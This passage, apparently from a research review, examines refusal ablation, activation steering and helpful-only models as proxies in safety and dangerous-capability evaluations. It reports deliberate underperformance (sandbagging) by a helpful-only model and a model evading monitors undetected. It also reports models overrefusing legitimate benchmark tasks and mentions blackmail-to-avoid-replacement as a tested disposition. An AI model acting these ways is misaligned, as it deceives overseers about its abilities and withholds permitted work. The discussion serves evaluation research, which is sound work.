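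Other methods get different answers out of similar models. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* asked a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters each sensitive question ten times, and the combined answers contained 26 percent of the relevant facts. After general honesty training that included nothing on the censored topics, the model produced 73 percent, so it must already have held much of this information. The paper predicted that ablation would largely remove censorship from questions a model always refuses. Lin's experiment is a closer test of that prediction, and its results count against it, although Lin didn't measure how many of the new answers followed the government's line.

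What an edited model says also depends on what the researcher counts as a refusal. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) counted evasions, omissions and answers that followed the government's position as refusals. Steering a Qwen3 model with 80 billion parameters against this broader category cut such answers from 92.35 to 23.82 percent of responses, and the model still refused 99 percent of harmful requests. The researchers didn't check whether the new answers were accurate. Khursheed and colleagues used different models and questions, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, one edited Qwen model nearly always repeats the government's position and another seldom does, so a tester can't treat both as what Qwen would say without refusals.

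### Evidence that character stays the same

Two reports suggest that ablation changes a model's character very little. In preliminary experiments with Llama-3 8B, Arditi and colleagues found no change in the model's personality in conversation. On a random sample of harmless instructions, the original and edited models gave nearly indistinguishable, often identical replies. The edited model could still write out a standard refusal when asked to repeat it, so the edit hadn't simply blocked certain phrases.

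A comparison like this would reveal a new tone or an obvious change in manner, but probably not a moderate shift in judgement. If each model answered 20 yes-or-no questions and said yes about half the time, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 16 percentage points, more than the 12.2-point shift in the edited Gemma model's forecasts. Arditi and colleagues also had the models always write the most probable token, which hides smaller changes in probability. Some replies did differ in content. When asked to summarise a successful small business, both versions chose the same eyewear company, but the original mentioned its five million customers and the edited model mentioned its $1.5 billion valuation.

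In the other report, the researcher who commented on the style of training examples wrote that, in the same week of experiments, ablation was "quite surgical" and preserved the original models' propensities, while training on harmful compliance caused some misalignment and slightly more power-seeking. The comment includes no figures for the edited models. Those models still refused some requests, so the edits may have been too weak to affect much else.

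If the comment is right, ablation is the better way to make a proxy for studying tendencies such as power-seeking. This would be compatible with the stock experiment, because a model can become more optimistic about share prices without wanting power, but it is harder to reconcile with the misalignment that Khursheed and colleagues found in their edited Qwen model. The two results may describe different edits, since people can remove refusal in different ways and to different degrees. Running both sets of tests on several edits of the same original model, each of measured strength, would show whether the disagreement comes from the model or from the edit.

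## Surveys of the side effects of steering

The stock-market study measured a handful of properties in two edited models. To learn how common side effects are, researchers have to measure many behaviours after many edits. The broadest studies that do this mostly use activation steering, which adds a direction instead of removing one. Steering suits these surveys because researchers can make a vector for almost any behaviour and vary its strength. The vectors often come from the same difference-in-means calculation as the refusal direction, so the results are relevant to ablation, though they may not hold for it.

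### Sixty-seven behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues listed 67 behaviours, including taking initiative, giving examples, disclosing uncertainty and detecting harmful intent. They made steering vectors for these behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and measured each vector's effect on all 67. The result is a cross-effect matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

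One entry in the matrix might be the effect of steering initiative on how readily the model gives examples. To estimate it, the researchers used 96 prompts, 16 from each of six settings that ranged from coding and creative writing to upset users and borderline-harmful requests. The variety matters because a behaviour can change only where it has a chance to appear. For each prompt, they steered the model at five strengths, from negative to positive, within the range where it still wrote normal text, and sampled four replies at each strength. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every reply on every behaviour, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers fitted a straight line to the 20 scores for each prompt, averaged the 96 slopes, and multiplied the result by the width of the range of strengths.

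Suppose the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average scores for giving examples are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The slope is 0.1 and the range is 4 units wide, so the entry is 0.4, which is the difference between the scores at the two extremes. The original model is at strength 0, so even the most strongly steered versions differ from it by only 0.2.

Ong and colleagues counted an entry as a side effect only if it was statistically significant after correcting for the thousands of entries they tested. They also excluded the rows of vectors that failed to change the behaviour they targeted, which left 52 steered behaviours in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. Of the remaining pairs, 33 percent showed a side effect in Gemma-3-4B, 49 percent in Gemma-3-12B and 50 percent in Qwen, so the average vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours, depending on the model. Some vectors had far fewer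 side effects than others. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only 9.

Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points from one extreme to the other, so a steered model would typically differ from its original by little more than 0.1 points on any one behaviour. The largest effect in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points. The study could rarely detect effects below about 0.1 points, so the true share of affected pairs may be higher.

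Steering with random directions at 7.5 times the normal strength changed scores by only about 0.007 points, roughly a thirtieth of the median side effect. The side effects in the matrix are therefore unlikely to come from general disturbance, although this check covered only six entries.

The scores depend on an AI judge. A second judge from another developer ranked the replies it rescored in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the two sets of ratings met the study's standard for agreement on only four of them.

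### One pattern behind many side effects

A single pattern explained about 64 percent of the variance in each model's matrix. It runs from terse responses to elaborate ones, in which the model takes more initiative, explains in more depth and gives learners more support. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative raised the score for giving examples by 0.91, and steering towards minimal answers lowered the score for initiative by 0.90. A vector for clear explanations of policies also raised initiative, by 1.09. Vectors with quite different names thus partly control how much the model elaborates.

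The pattern seems to come mainly from steering, rather than from a biased judge giving long replies higher marks for everything. Such a bias would also affect ordinary replies, but when Ong and colleagues scored unsteered replies on the same 67 behaviours, the strongest pattern explained only 8.6 to 10 percent of the variance. Reply length accounted for at most 19 percent of the side effects. The pattern doesn't explain all the side effects, since about half of the significant ones stayed much the same after the researchers removed it from the matrix.

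A steered model is therefore a doubtful stand-in for the original on any measure affected by how much detail it gives, such as the share of answers containing at least one falsehood. The study did not test ablation, but the longer justifications in the stock-market study suggest that ablation can have a similar effect.

### Why similarity between vectors is a poor guide

Researchers would need to do much less testing if they could predict side effects by comparing vectors. They usually compute the cosine similarity between two steering vectors and assume that similar vectors have similar effects. Overlap determines the immediate change in a linear readout, but the finished reply also depends on what the later layers do.

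In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent. The similarity between two behaviours is the same in both directions, so for these pairs any similarity measure must predict one of the two effects incorrectly.

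This asymmetry limits how well similarity measures can predict side effects, but it explains only part of their failure. A measure that got one sign wrong in each of these pairs and everything else right would be wrong about only 9 to 13 percent of the effects in mutually coupled pairs. The measures that Ong and colleagues tested did much worse. Cosine similarity explained 6.1 percent of the variance in side effects in Gemma-3-4B, 0.9 percent in Gemma-3-12B and 19.4 percent in Qwen. The best variant for each model explained 21.5, 23.2 and 19.4 percent respectively, but identifying it required the measured matrix. A vector's low similarity to the refusal direction was also no evidence that steering with it would leave refusal unchanged.

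Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reached a similar conclusion with seven behaviours in four other models. Across 1,176 measurements, the rank correlation between the cosine similarity of two vectors and the effect of one on the behaviour targeted by the other was 0.29. The correlation between the absolute values was 0.04. Similarity therefore weakly predicted the direction of a change in behaviour and barely predicted its size.

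### Forecasting side effects from the original model

Ong and colleagues developed a forecast that represents the steered behaviour by its steering vector and the measured behaviour by a linear probe that detects it in ordinary text. The predicted effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B can therefore differ from the predicted effect of steering B on A.

The method needs only 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered replies per model, compared with about 128,000 steered ones for the full matrix. The researchers record the activations behind these replies at two places, the layer where they would add the vector and a layer four or five steps later. At the later layer, they train a probe rⱼ to predict the judge's score for each behaviour j. They also fit a matrix W that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. The forecast effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

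(Wvᵢ)ᵀrⱼ,

where vᵢ is the steering vector. W estimates what the vector will have become by the later layer, and the dot product measures how much the result moves the probe.

An invented example with two-number vectors shows how the forecast can be asymmetric. Suppose that W leaves vectors unchanged, and that the steering vectors for behaviours A and B are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0.6 in either order. Suppose also that the probes for A and B are (0.8, −0.9) and (0.5, 0.3). Steering A then raises B's probe score by 0.5, but steering B changes A's probe score by 0.48 − 0.72 = −0.24. Each vector still increases its own behaviour's score, by 0.8 for A and 0.54 for B.

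The researchers tested the method on behaviours whose measured side effects they had withheld. For the 10 percent of side effects it predicted would be largest, the method got the direction right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and measured side effects of a new steering vector. The last row is an estimate of the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow.

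| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Forecast from unsteered text | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The forecast is clearly better than cosine similarity but far from the ceiling. These tests cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. Replacing W's prediction with the real change in activations after steering helped only modestly, so most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes.

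The method is less useful for predicting how large a side effect will be. Size depended more on the behaviour being measured, which explained 34 to 49 percent of the variance, than on the behaviour being steered, which explained 5 to 15 percent. Some behaviours move easily under almost any vector, so a researcher studying one of them has reason to be cautious about every steered model, even if the vector seems unrelated. The method can suggest which side effects to test first, but it gets the direction wrong in about a quarter of the cases it flags, so it can't replace testing them.

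### Strength and capability

A stronger vector usually changes the target behaviour more but does more damage. Raj measured this trade-off in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The seven behaviours included sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, acceptance of shutdown and a preference for short-term reward. Each question offered two answers, one of which showed the behaviour, and Raj recorded the probability of that answer at nine strengths from negative to positive. Raj also measured accuracy at these strengths on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text. Together, the measurements show how much capability a model loses with each additional change in behaviour.

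Raj then looked for the largest change in behaviour that kept the loss on each of the three benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. To allow for chance, Raj applied the limit to the lower end of the confidence interval. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions gave 56 cases. Raj chose a steering strength for each case, then retested behaviour and capability at that strength on new questions.

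| Permitted loss | Cases with a usable strength | Cases that passed both new tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

The changes in behaviour carried over to new questions, averaging 12.5 percentage points on the questions used to choose the settings and 12.4 on the new ones. Of the 24 cases under the 1-point limit on capability, 23 kept their effect on behaviour on the new questions, but only 9 stayed within the limit.

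Some of those failures may be due to the test's imprecision. Suppose an edit changes 3 percent of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, and each change is equally likely to gain or lose a mark. The edit does no harm on average, but the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.9 points either side of the measured change. If the measured score fell by more than about 0.1 points, the interval would include a loss of more than 1 point, and the edit would fail the 1-point limit. This would happen roughly four times in ten. Raj acknowledges that such uncertainty may partly explain the low survival at this limit.

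Raj compared the steering vectors with three kinds of control vector. The first were random vectors of the same length. The second came from the same examples, with the two answers in each pair swapped at random. The third were random vectors scaled to produce the same KL divergence as the steering vector on unrelated prompts. This third comparison is more demanding because vectors of equal length can disrupt a model's output by very different amounts. The average change in the target behaviour was close to zero for all three, so the effect on behaviour depends on the learned direction. Raj did not report the controls' effect on capability, so the loss of accuracy could still come from general disturbance to the model.

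Performance still fell on benchmarks that the limits did not cover. At the settings chosen under the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.2 points. Raj used only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases, so the figure for any one case is imprecise. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text. Their perplexity rose by 6.6 percent on average, and the increase was closely correlated with the strength of steering. As with refusal removal, good scores on multiple-choice tests were weak evidence that a model could still work through a problem.

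The trade-off occurs with more than one way of making vectors. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods of control on two Gemma 2 models, using up to 500 concepts that the models had to work into their answers. Within a method, stronger expression of the concept generally came with greater side effects. Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a carefully written prompt also caused more side effects. Steering also tended to harm fluency and relevance more on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish than on the English prompts used for calibration, even where the model expressed the concept as intended. A steered model that passes its checks in one language may therefore be a worse proxy for the original in another.

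The loss of general capability varies between steering methods. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fixed one strength for each method. In Llama models, adding the average difference in activations between paired examples often left general capability almost unchanged, while two methods based on principal components, the main axes of variation in the activations, caused larger and more consistent losses.

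Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, report the most encouraging results on capability. Their method rotates an activation within a plane that contains the refusal direction, which preserves the activation's length and leaves everything outside the plane unchanged. Their preferred version rotates only activations that already point towards refusal. They tested models of 3 to 14 billion parameters at regular intervals around the full circle, from refusal to compliance and back. Scores on six shortened benchmarks mostly stayed close to those of the original models, and some rose.

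The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, whose scores fell on all six benchmarks over part of the circle. On mathematics, it often gave the right answer in the wrong format, so the strict marking rule exaggerated the loss. When Vu and Nguyen rotated every activation, both 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text, while the larger models stayed coherent. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, too few to rule out losses of a few points. The results are consistent with the cross-effect matrix, because a model can keep its benchmark scores while its behaviour changes in many small ways.

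### Side effects on other safety properties

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured side effects on properties that matter for safety. They tested five methods, two that remove a direction and three that add one, on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The edits aimed to suppress refusal or to reduce hallucination or bias. After each edit, they tested the model on 18 datasets covering nine areas, including social behaviour, reasoning, honesty and moral judgement.

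They summarise the side effects of an edit in a number they call entanglement:

E = √[(1/n) Σ (y′ − y)²],

where y is the original model's score on a dataset, y′ is the edited model's score, and the sum runs over the n datasets outside the area the edit was meant to change. If four such scores each change by 5 points, E is 5 points. If one changes by 20 and the other three stay the same, the average change is still 5, but E is 10, because squaring gives more weight to large changes.

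Squaring also makes an improvement count as much as a loss. This suits the study of proxies, because a model that has become less sycophantic than its original is a poor guide to how sycophantic the original is. But chance differences also increase E. If each score had a random error of 3 points, an edit with no real effect would have an E of about 3, so small values are not evidence of side effects.

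Reasoning scores were fairly stable, while social behaviours such as sycophancy changed the most, worsening by up to 76 percent. Suppressing refusal often worsened judgement on everyday moral questions, by up to 26 percent. Steering against hallucination changed how often models agreed with political opinions, shifting some to the right by up to 25 percent and others to the left by up to 28 percent. No single correction would work for every model, as with stated confidence in the stock-market study.

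These results come from edits that had already met a limit of 0.1 on KL divergence for harmless prompts. Without that filter, entanglement rose in most cases and often more than doubled, so the filter reduced the side effects but did not remove them. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, a separate study of steering against excessive refusal, Goyal and Daumé found that steering with a harmless aim can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when its general abilities are largely intact.

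### Whether a vector does what its name suggests

Researchers name a vector after the examples they used to make it, but its effect may not match the name. Raj's hallucination vectors worked as expected in multiple-choice tests, where adding them made invented answers more likely and subtracting them had the opposite effect. When the models wrote freely, an AI judge gave the originals an average hallucination score of 1.86 on a scale from 0 to 4. Both adding and subtracting the vectors raised the score to about 2.08. It would therefore be wrong to treat the models with subtracted vectors as versions of the originals that hallucinate less when writing freely.

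A vector that reliably increases the named behaviour may be increasing something broader. Comparing it with a random vector can't reveal this, because a random vector changes neither the named behaviour nor the broader one. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) used a better control, a vector made in the same way for a competing target. Their targets were Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. The two can reach the same verdict for different reasons, so they tested the reasoning in the answer.

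For each framework, three models received a set of moral dilemmas, once with an instruction defining the framework and once with a neutral instruction to decide and explain. The difference in activations between the two gave the steering vector. The steered models then answered new dilemmas, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how far it applied each framework.

Asking for a Kantian or utilitarian framework in the prompt raised that framework's score and lowered the other's, moving them apart by 0.75 to 1 point. The steering vectors moved both scores together. Even at the higher of two strengths, the scores under the Kantian and utilitarian vectors differed by at most a few hundredths of a point. Xu and Sun set one-twelfth of a point as the smallest useful difference, and the matching vector's advantage was reliably below this in every configuration of the main experiment.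 At the higher strength, the two vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in between a twentieth and a third of cases, a result that doesn't depend on a judge. In Qwen, most of these identical answers also matched the unsteered model's.

The explanation is that the two vectors are mostly the same. Any two vectors can be written as s + d and s − d, where s is their average and d is half their difference. Suppose the Kantian vector is (3, 0.8) and the utilitarian one is (3, −0.8). Then s is (3, 0) and d is (0, 0.8), so d accounts for only 6.6 percent of each vector's squared length. In the real models, the figure was 5 to 8 percent. The shared part pointed in much the same direction as the activation change caused by an instruction to apply an ethical framework, without naming one. Each vector therefore mostly represented a request for ethical theory in general, and only a small part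 of it specified which theory.

The same method can produce distinct vectors when the targets have less in common. Xu and Sun made vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, and each moved answers towards its own tone. At twice their natural size, these vectors produced between a quarter and two-fifths of the separation that prompting did. For the ethical frameworks, steering along d alone produced a similar fraction only when d was well above its natural size. At its natural size, it produced about a tenth, no more than a random direction did.

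The main experiment used only eight new dilemmas, though the central result held in 24 more. A second AI judge's Kantian scores agreed only weakly with the first's, but its scores led to the same conclusion about the vectors. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones might separate the frameworks better.

Refusal vectors have a similar problem. Joad and colleagues made directions for different kinds of refusal, and adding any of them had much the same effect. A researcher who had tested only the safety direction, and compared it only with random vectors, could have concluded that it controlled safety refusals specifically. For the same reason, a vector meant to suppress a model's awareness of being tested needs to be compared with vectors for related traits as well as random ones.

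## Edited models in tests of dangerous capability

Developers and outside testers want to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. A refusal scores the same as a failure, so they often test an edited or helpful-only version instead. When that version fails a task, they have to decide whether the original also lacks the ability or the change damaged it.

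Refusals distort even ordinary benchmarks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results. The model flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and handed the work to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A model that refuses 35 of 100 tasks and solves 39 of the rest scores 39 percent if refusals count as failures, but it would score 74 percent if it could have solved every task it refused. Its results on the tasks it attempted are a poor guide to how it would do on the others, because models refuse by subject.

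An edit can also cause refusals. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes models that refused almost everything involving harmful content after researchers deleted some of their weights, including requests to identify a harmful prompt or explain the harm. Until the researchers found a way around the refusals, they couldn't tell whether the models had lost these abilities or a "refusal gate" was hiding them.

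### The safety-gap study

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) give the full results of a trial by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a released model and the same model without its safeguards. Measuring this gap directly would use realistic dangerous requests with expert answers. They know of no such benchmark, and publishing one could be a security risk.

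They therefore multiply two separate measurements. One is accuracy on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, which test related knowledge but are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The other is the rate of compliance with 1,111 dangerous open-ended requests written by another language model. An AI judge decided whether each reply complied, but not whether it was correct.

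The models came from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families and had from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The researchers removed refusal by directional ablation and, separately, by further training. The table gives the biology results for ablation as percentages, and the last column is accuracy multiplied by compliance.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 57 → 56 | 2 → 67 | 1 → 38 |
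| Llama-3.2 3B | 66 → 66 | 3 → 85 | 2 → 56 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 73 → 74 | 0 → 98 | 0 → 73 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 82 → 82 | 18 → 99 | 15 → 81 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67 → 65 | 75 → 92 | 50 → 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75 → 74 | 43 → 99 | 32 → 73 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81 → 81 | 20 → 100 | 16 → 81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84 → 84 | 21 → 98 | 18 → 82 |

Ablation hardly changed accuracy. Across nine ablated models (including Llama-3.1 70B, which the table omits) and three subjects, all 27 scores stayed within two points of the original model's and fell by an average of 0.2 points. Further training sometimes lowered accuracy more. The largest losses, of 8 and 9 points in computer security, came from training the two largest Qwen models on 1,000 harmless examples. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the developers' safety training mainly reduced compliance and left the knowledge in place.

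They also conclude that the safety gap widens as models grow. The numbers support this, but larger models' greater knowledge is only part of the reason. Between the smallest and largest ablated Llama models in the table, accuracy and compliance each rose by a factor of about 1.5, so roughly half of the growth in their product came from the edit working better on larger models. In the Qwen family, the gap grew from 10 points to 65, more because the original models refused more (their product fell from 50 to 18) than because the ablated models' product rose from 60 to 82.

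The product also depends on how refusal was removed. The researchers could not produce a good ablated version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, so they instead trained it on 51 examples of compliance with harmful requests. It scored 85 percent for accuracy and complied with 80 percent of the biology requests, for a product of 68. The ablated 70-billion-parameter model has a product of 81. Ranked by this product, the larger model would look less dangerous, although it had slightly more knowledge, because training removed less of its refusal than ablation removed from the smaller model.

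Multiplying the two rates assumes that whether a model complies is independent of whether it knows the answer. The ablated 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 56 percent for accuracy and 67 percent for compliance, which gives a product of 38 percent. If both figures described the same questions, the share it both complied with and answered correctly could be anywhere from 23 to 56 percent. This uncertainty nearly disappears when compliance is close to 100 percent. Guessing inflates the product, since a model that knew nothing but complied with everything would still score 25 percent on four-option questions.

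*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, treats knowledge, resistance to harmful requests and the severity of harmful answers separately. It argues that knowledge alone overstates the risk from a model that refuses, while a high refusal rate understates the risk if the model's few answers are usable. Reporting accuracy and compliance separately would likewise show that the product of the two was lower for the 405-billion-parameter model because of its refusals.

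The accuracy test didn't need an edited model, because the researchers recorded which answer letter had the highest probability and so got an answer even when the model was about to refuse. This allowed a direct comparison with the original, but only for knowledge that a single letter can express. The tests that most need a version without refusals involve long, open-ended work.

The closest evidence in the study comes from 100 harmless trivia questions, which the models answered in their own words and an AI judge graded for quality. After training on the harmful examples, Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy in biology stayed at 73 percent, but its answer quality fell from 93 to 70 percent. Its ablated version scored 92 percent for quality. Among the ablated models, Qwen2.5 1.5B had the largest fall, at 5 points. Ablation reduced answer quality less than training did on this test, although short trivia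 answers are also very different from a plan with many steps.

### Why a success is stronger evidence than a failure

Deleting a direction doesn't give a model any information about a task, so an ablated model's success is good evidence that the original has the ability. Failure is weaker evidence that the original lacks it, because the edit may have damaged the ability or left some refusals in place.

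Suppose a tester starts with a 50 percent estimate that the original model can do a task. If the original can't, the edited model has a 2 percent chance of passing by luck. If it can, there is some chance that the edit broke the ability. The table gives the updated probability that the original can do the task, given the edited model's result.

| Chance that the edit broke the ability | After a success | After a failure |
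|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 98 percent | 5 percent |
| 30 percent | 97 percent | 23 percent |

A tester can rely on an edited model's success without knowing exactly how much the edit damaged the model. The risk of damage barely changes what a success implies, but it makes a failure much less informative.

A success is less convincing when luck or added information could explain it. With a 25 percent chance of guessing correctly and a 5 percent risk of damage, a single success raises the probability that the original has the capability only to 79 percent. The tester therefore needs many questions or a task that is hard to pass by luck. Training examples can also teach a model about the task. The 51 examples in the safety-gap study are too few to teach a subject, but a developer who trains a helpful-only version on thousands of detailed answers to dangerous questions can't attribute all of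 its successes to the original.

### What a low score leaves open

Removing refusal typically lowered scores on hard reasoning tasks by 5 to 30 percent of their original value. The original score is the edited score divided by 1 − r, where r is the fraction lost. So if an edited model scores 60 percent, the original could score anywhere from 60/0.95 = 63 percent to 60/0.70 = 86 percent.

This matters most when a developer has set a limit. Suppose the developer would need stronger safeguards at a score of 70 percent. If the edited model scores 60 percent, it is below the limit, but the original could be well above it. If editing might remove 30 percent of the original's score, the edited model would have to score below 49 percent to show that the original is below the limit.

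Chance widens the range further. If the test had 100 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval around a score of 60 percent would run from about 50 to 70 percent. Allowing for the same losses, the original model's score could be anywhere from 53 to 99 percent. This range gives the tester a useful minimum but doesn't rule out a nearly perfect score.

A tester could try to narrow the range by measuring the loss on harmless tasks, which both versions will do, and applying it to the dangerous ones. However, the loss can differ between tasks. The Llama-3.1 8B model trained on harmful examples lost nothing on multiple-choice biology but about 25 percent of its score for answer quality. If it scored 60 percent on a dangerous open-ended task, a correction based on the biology test would put the original at 60 percent, and one based on answer quality would put it at 80 percent. The harmless tasks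 should therefore resemble the dangerous ones in subject, length and format, and even then the correction is an estimate rather than a limit.

### Helpful-only versions in system cards

Developers with access to the training process usually make a helpful-only version instead of ablating a direction. The 5 to 30 percent range comes from ablation and doesn't apply to these versions, but their failures are ambiguous for the same reason.

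Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared developers in July 2025 and found that some had tested helpful-only versions, while others reported no tests. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports only evaluations of a version close to the one xAI released. That version is the right one for measuring how the product behaves, but any refusals could hide the dangerous knowledge a test is meant to detect.

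Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that the company has used helpful-only versions of several recent models, including that one, for such tests. A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model. The fullest discussion of whether helpful-only versions match the models they stand in for is in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September. Refusals had lowered scores in expert testing, in trials of how much the model helps people, and in automated tests on known biological weapons. Several of the reported scores therefore come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, a copy of the model saved during training. The automated tests on new weapons used the final model.

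Anthropic calls the helpful-only snapshot "earlier (but representative)". It reports that the snapshot occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, but believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. The snapshot comes from an earlier point in training than the released model and wasn't trained to refuse. If the two models performed similarly on harmless biology tasks, that would be evidence that neither difference matters much, though it couldn't show how well the released model would do on the tasks it refuses.

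A more important difference is in the model's judgement. Experts who worked with the helpful-only version found overoptimistic plans, quantities wrong by a factor of ten, and figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic saw some of these faults in other versions too, but acknowledges that they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only one.

This affects one of the card's main conclusions, that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic based this conclusion partly on the model's poor technical calibration and its tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. If the helpful-only version makes more of these mistakes than the released model, the expert tests understate what the released model could do. The automated tests of the final model provide separate evidence and avoid this problem. Even a small drop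 in score could change a result near a threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one long virology task for which Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. A version that scored 5 percent lower would get 0.77.

Testing several versions is one way to reduce the risk. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes tests of multiple helpful-only snapshots, multiple safety-trained ones and the release candidate. Some did better in biology and others in computer security or autonomous work, so Anthropic's assessment counted scores achieved by any of them. An ability that training had damaged in one version could still appear in another. The highest of several scores will tend to be too high, which errs on the side of caution in a safety assessment. For five equally able versions with a standard error of 2 points each, it will be too high by about 2.3 points on average.

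### Underperforming on purpose

A model can also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Khursheed and colleagues gave models simple arithmetic problems along with information suggesting that a high score would interfere with a goal set in the system prompt. The helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the released version. In its written reasoning, it put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy, while the released version often recognised the situation as a test and rejected the premise.

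The other existing helpful-only models that Khursheed and colleagues tested underperformed about as often as their ordinary counterparts, or less often. Among the models they trained themselves, those that learned from invented documents underperformed significantly more often. A test of dangerous knowledge also does not have to give the model a conflicting goal. These results are therefore weak evidence that published scores are too low, but they are a reason to keep conflicting goals out of test prompts and to check the model's work for deliberate failure.

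Anthropic ran such a check on Mythos 5.1. An AI grader examined 500 randomly chosen transcripts of the helpful-only version on biology tests and rated none above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If the grader would have caught every case, the true rate was probably below 0.6 percent, but it may miss cases when the model is capable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without detection in tests that pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors. This finding does not show how often Astra does so in ordinary tests.

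### Ability and the risk of a deployed system

A model's capabilities are only part of the risk it poses. Anyone who can download a model's weights can remove its refusals, so an edited version is a reasonable guide to what an attacker could use. When a company runs the model on its own servers, users also face filters and limits on access that a helpful-only test leaves out.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has additional safeguards that block certain work in biology and computer security. A test of the underlying model therefore estimates the ability of both, while the risk depends on the safeguards and on who has access. Anthropic treats the model as able to help someone with basic technical training produce a known weapon, and relies on protections such as real-time filters to keep the risk low. An accurate estimate of ability can show how much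 those protections have to prevent, but it doesn't measure how well they work.

Safeguards can also change which model the user gets. When a conversation triggers one of Fable 5.1's filters, another model may continue it. Anthropic tested this complete system and found slightly worse behaviour on several measures, because the replacement models were less well aligned. They were also less capable of giving dangerous help. Testing only the helpful-only version or the final model would not have revealed this. OpenAI likewise notes that its jailbreak tests, which use adversarial prompts to try to get past a model's refusals, cover only the model, not the other safeguards in its products.

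A low refusal rate does not measure danger either. In an audit of 32 models, *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.82 between a proxy for ability to generate biological sequences and the rate of functionally harmful output. The proxy distinguished between models that refusal rates could not distinguish. A new version of a model could therefore become more dangerous while its refusal rate stayed the same.

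Testing both the helpful-only version and the fully trained model lets a developer report ability and behaviour separately. In Anthropic's tests of influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the level needed to run one autonomously, and the fully trained model refused. The refusals are direct evidence of how the released model behaves. The low ability score is less certain because training may have damaged the helpful-only version's abilities, although the wide margin makes it less likely that such damage changed the result. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 later scored within the range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test seemed to have reached its ceiling and used simulated people as targets.

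## Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

An alignment test measures a model's dispositions, such as whether it would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. Its result is useful only if the model would act the same way in deployment. Because awareness of being tested can make a model behave better, some evaluators steer the model to suppress that awareness and treat the steered model as a guide to how the original behaves in deployment.

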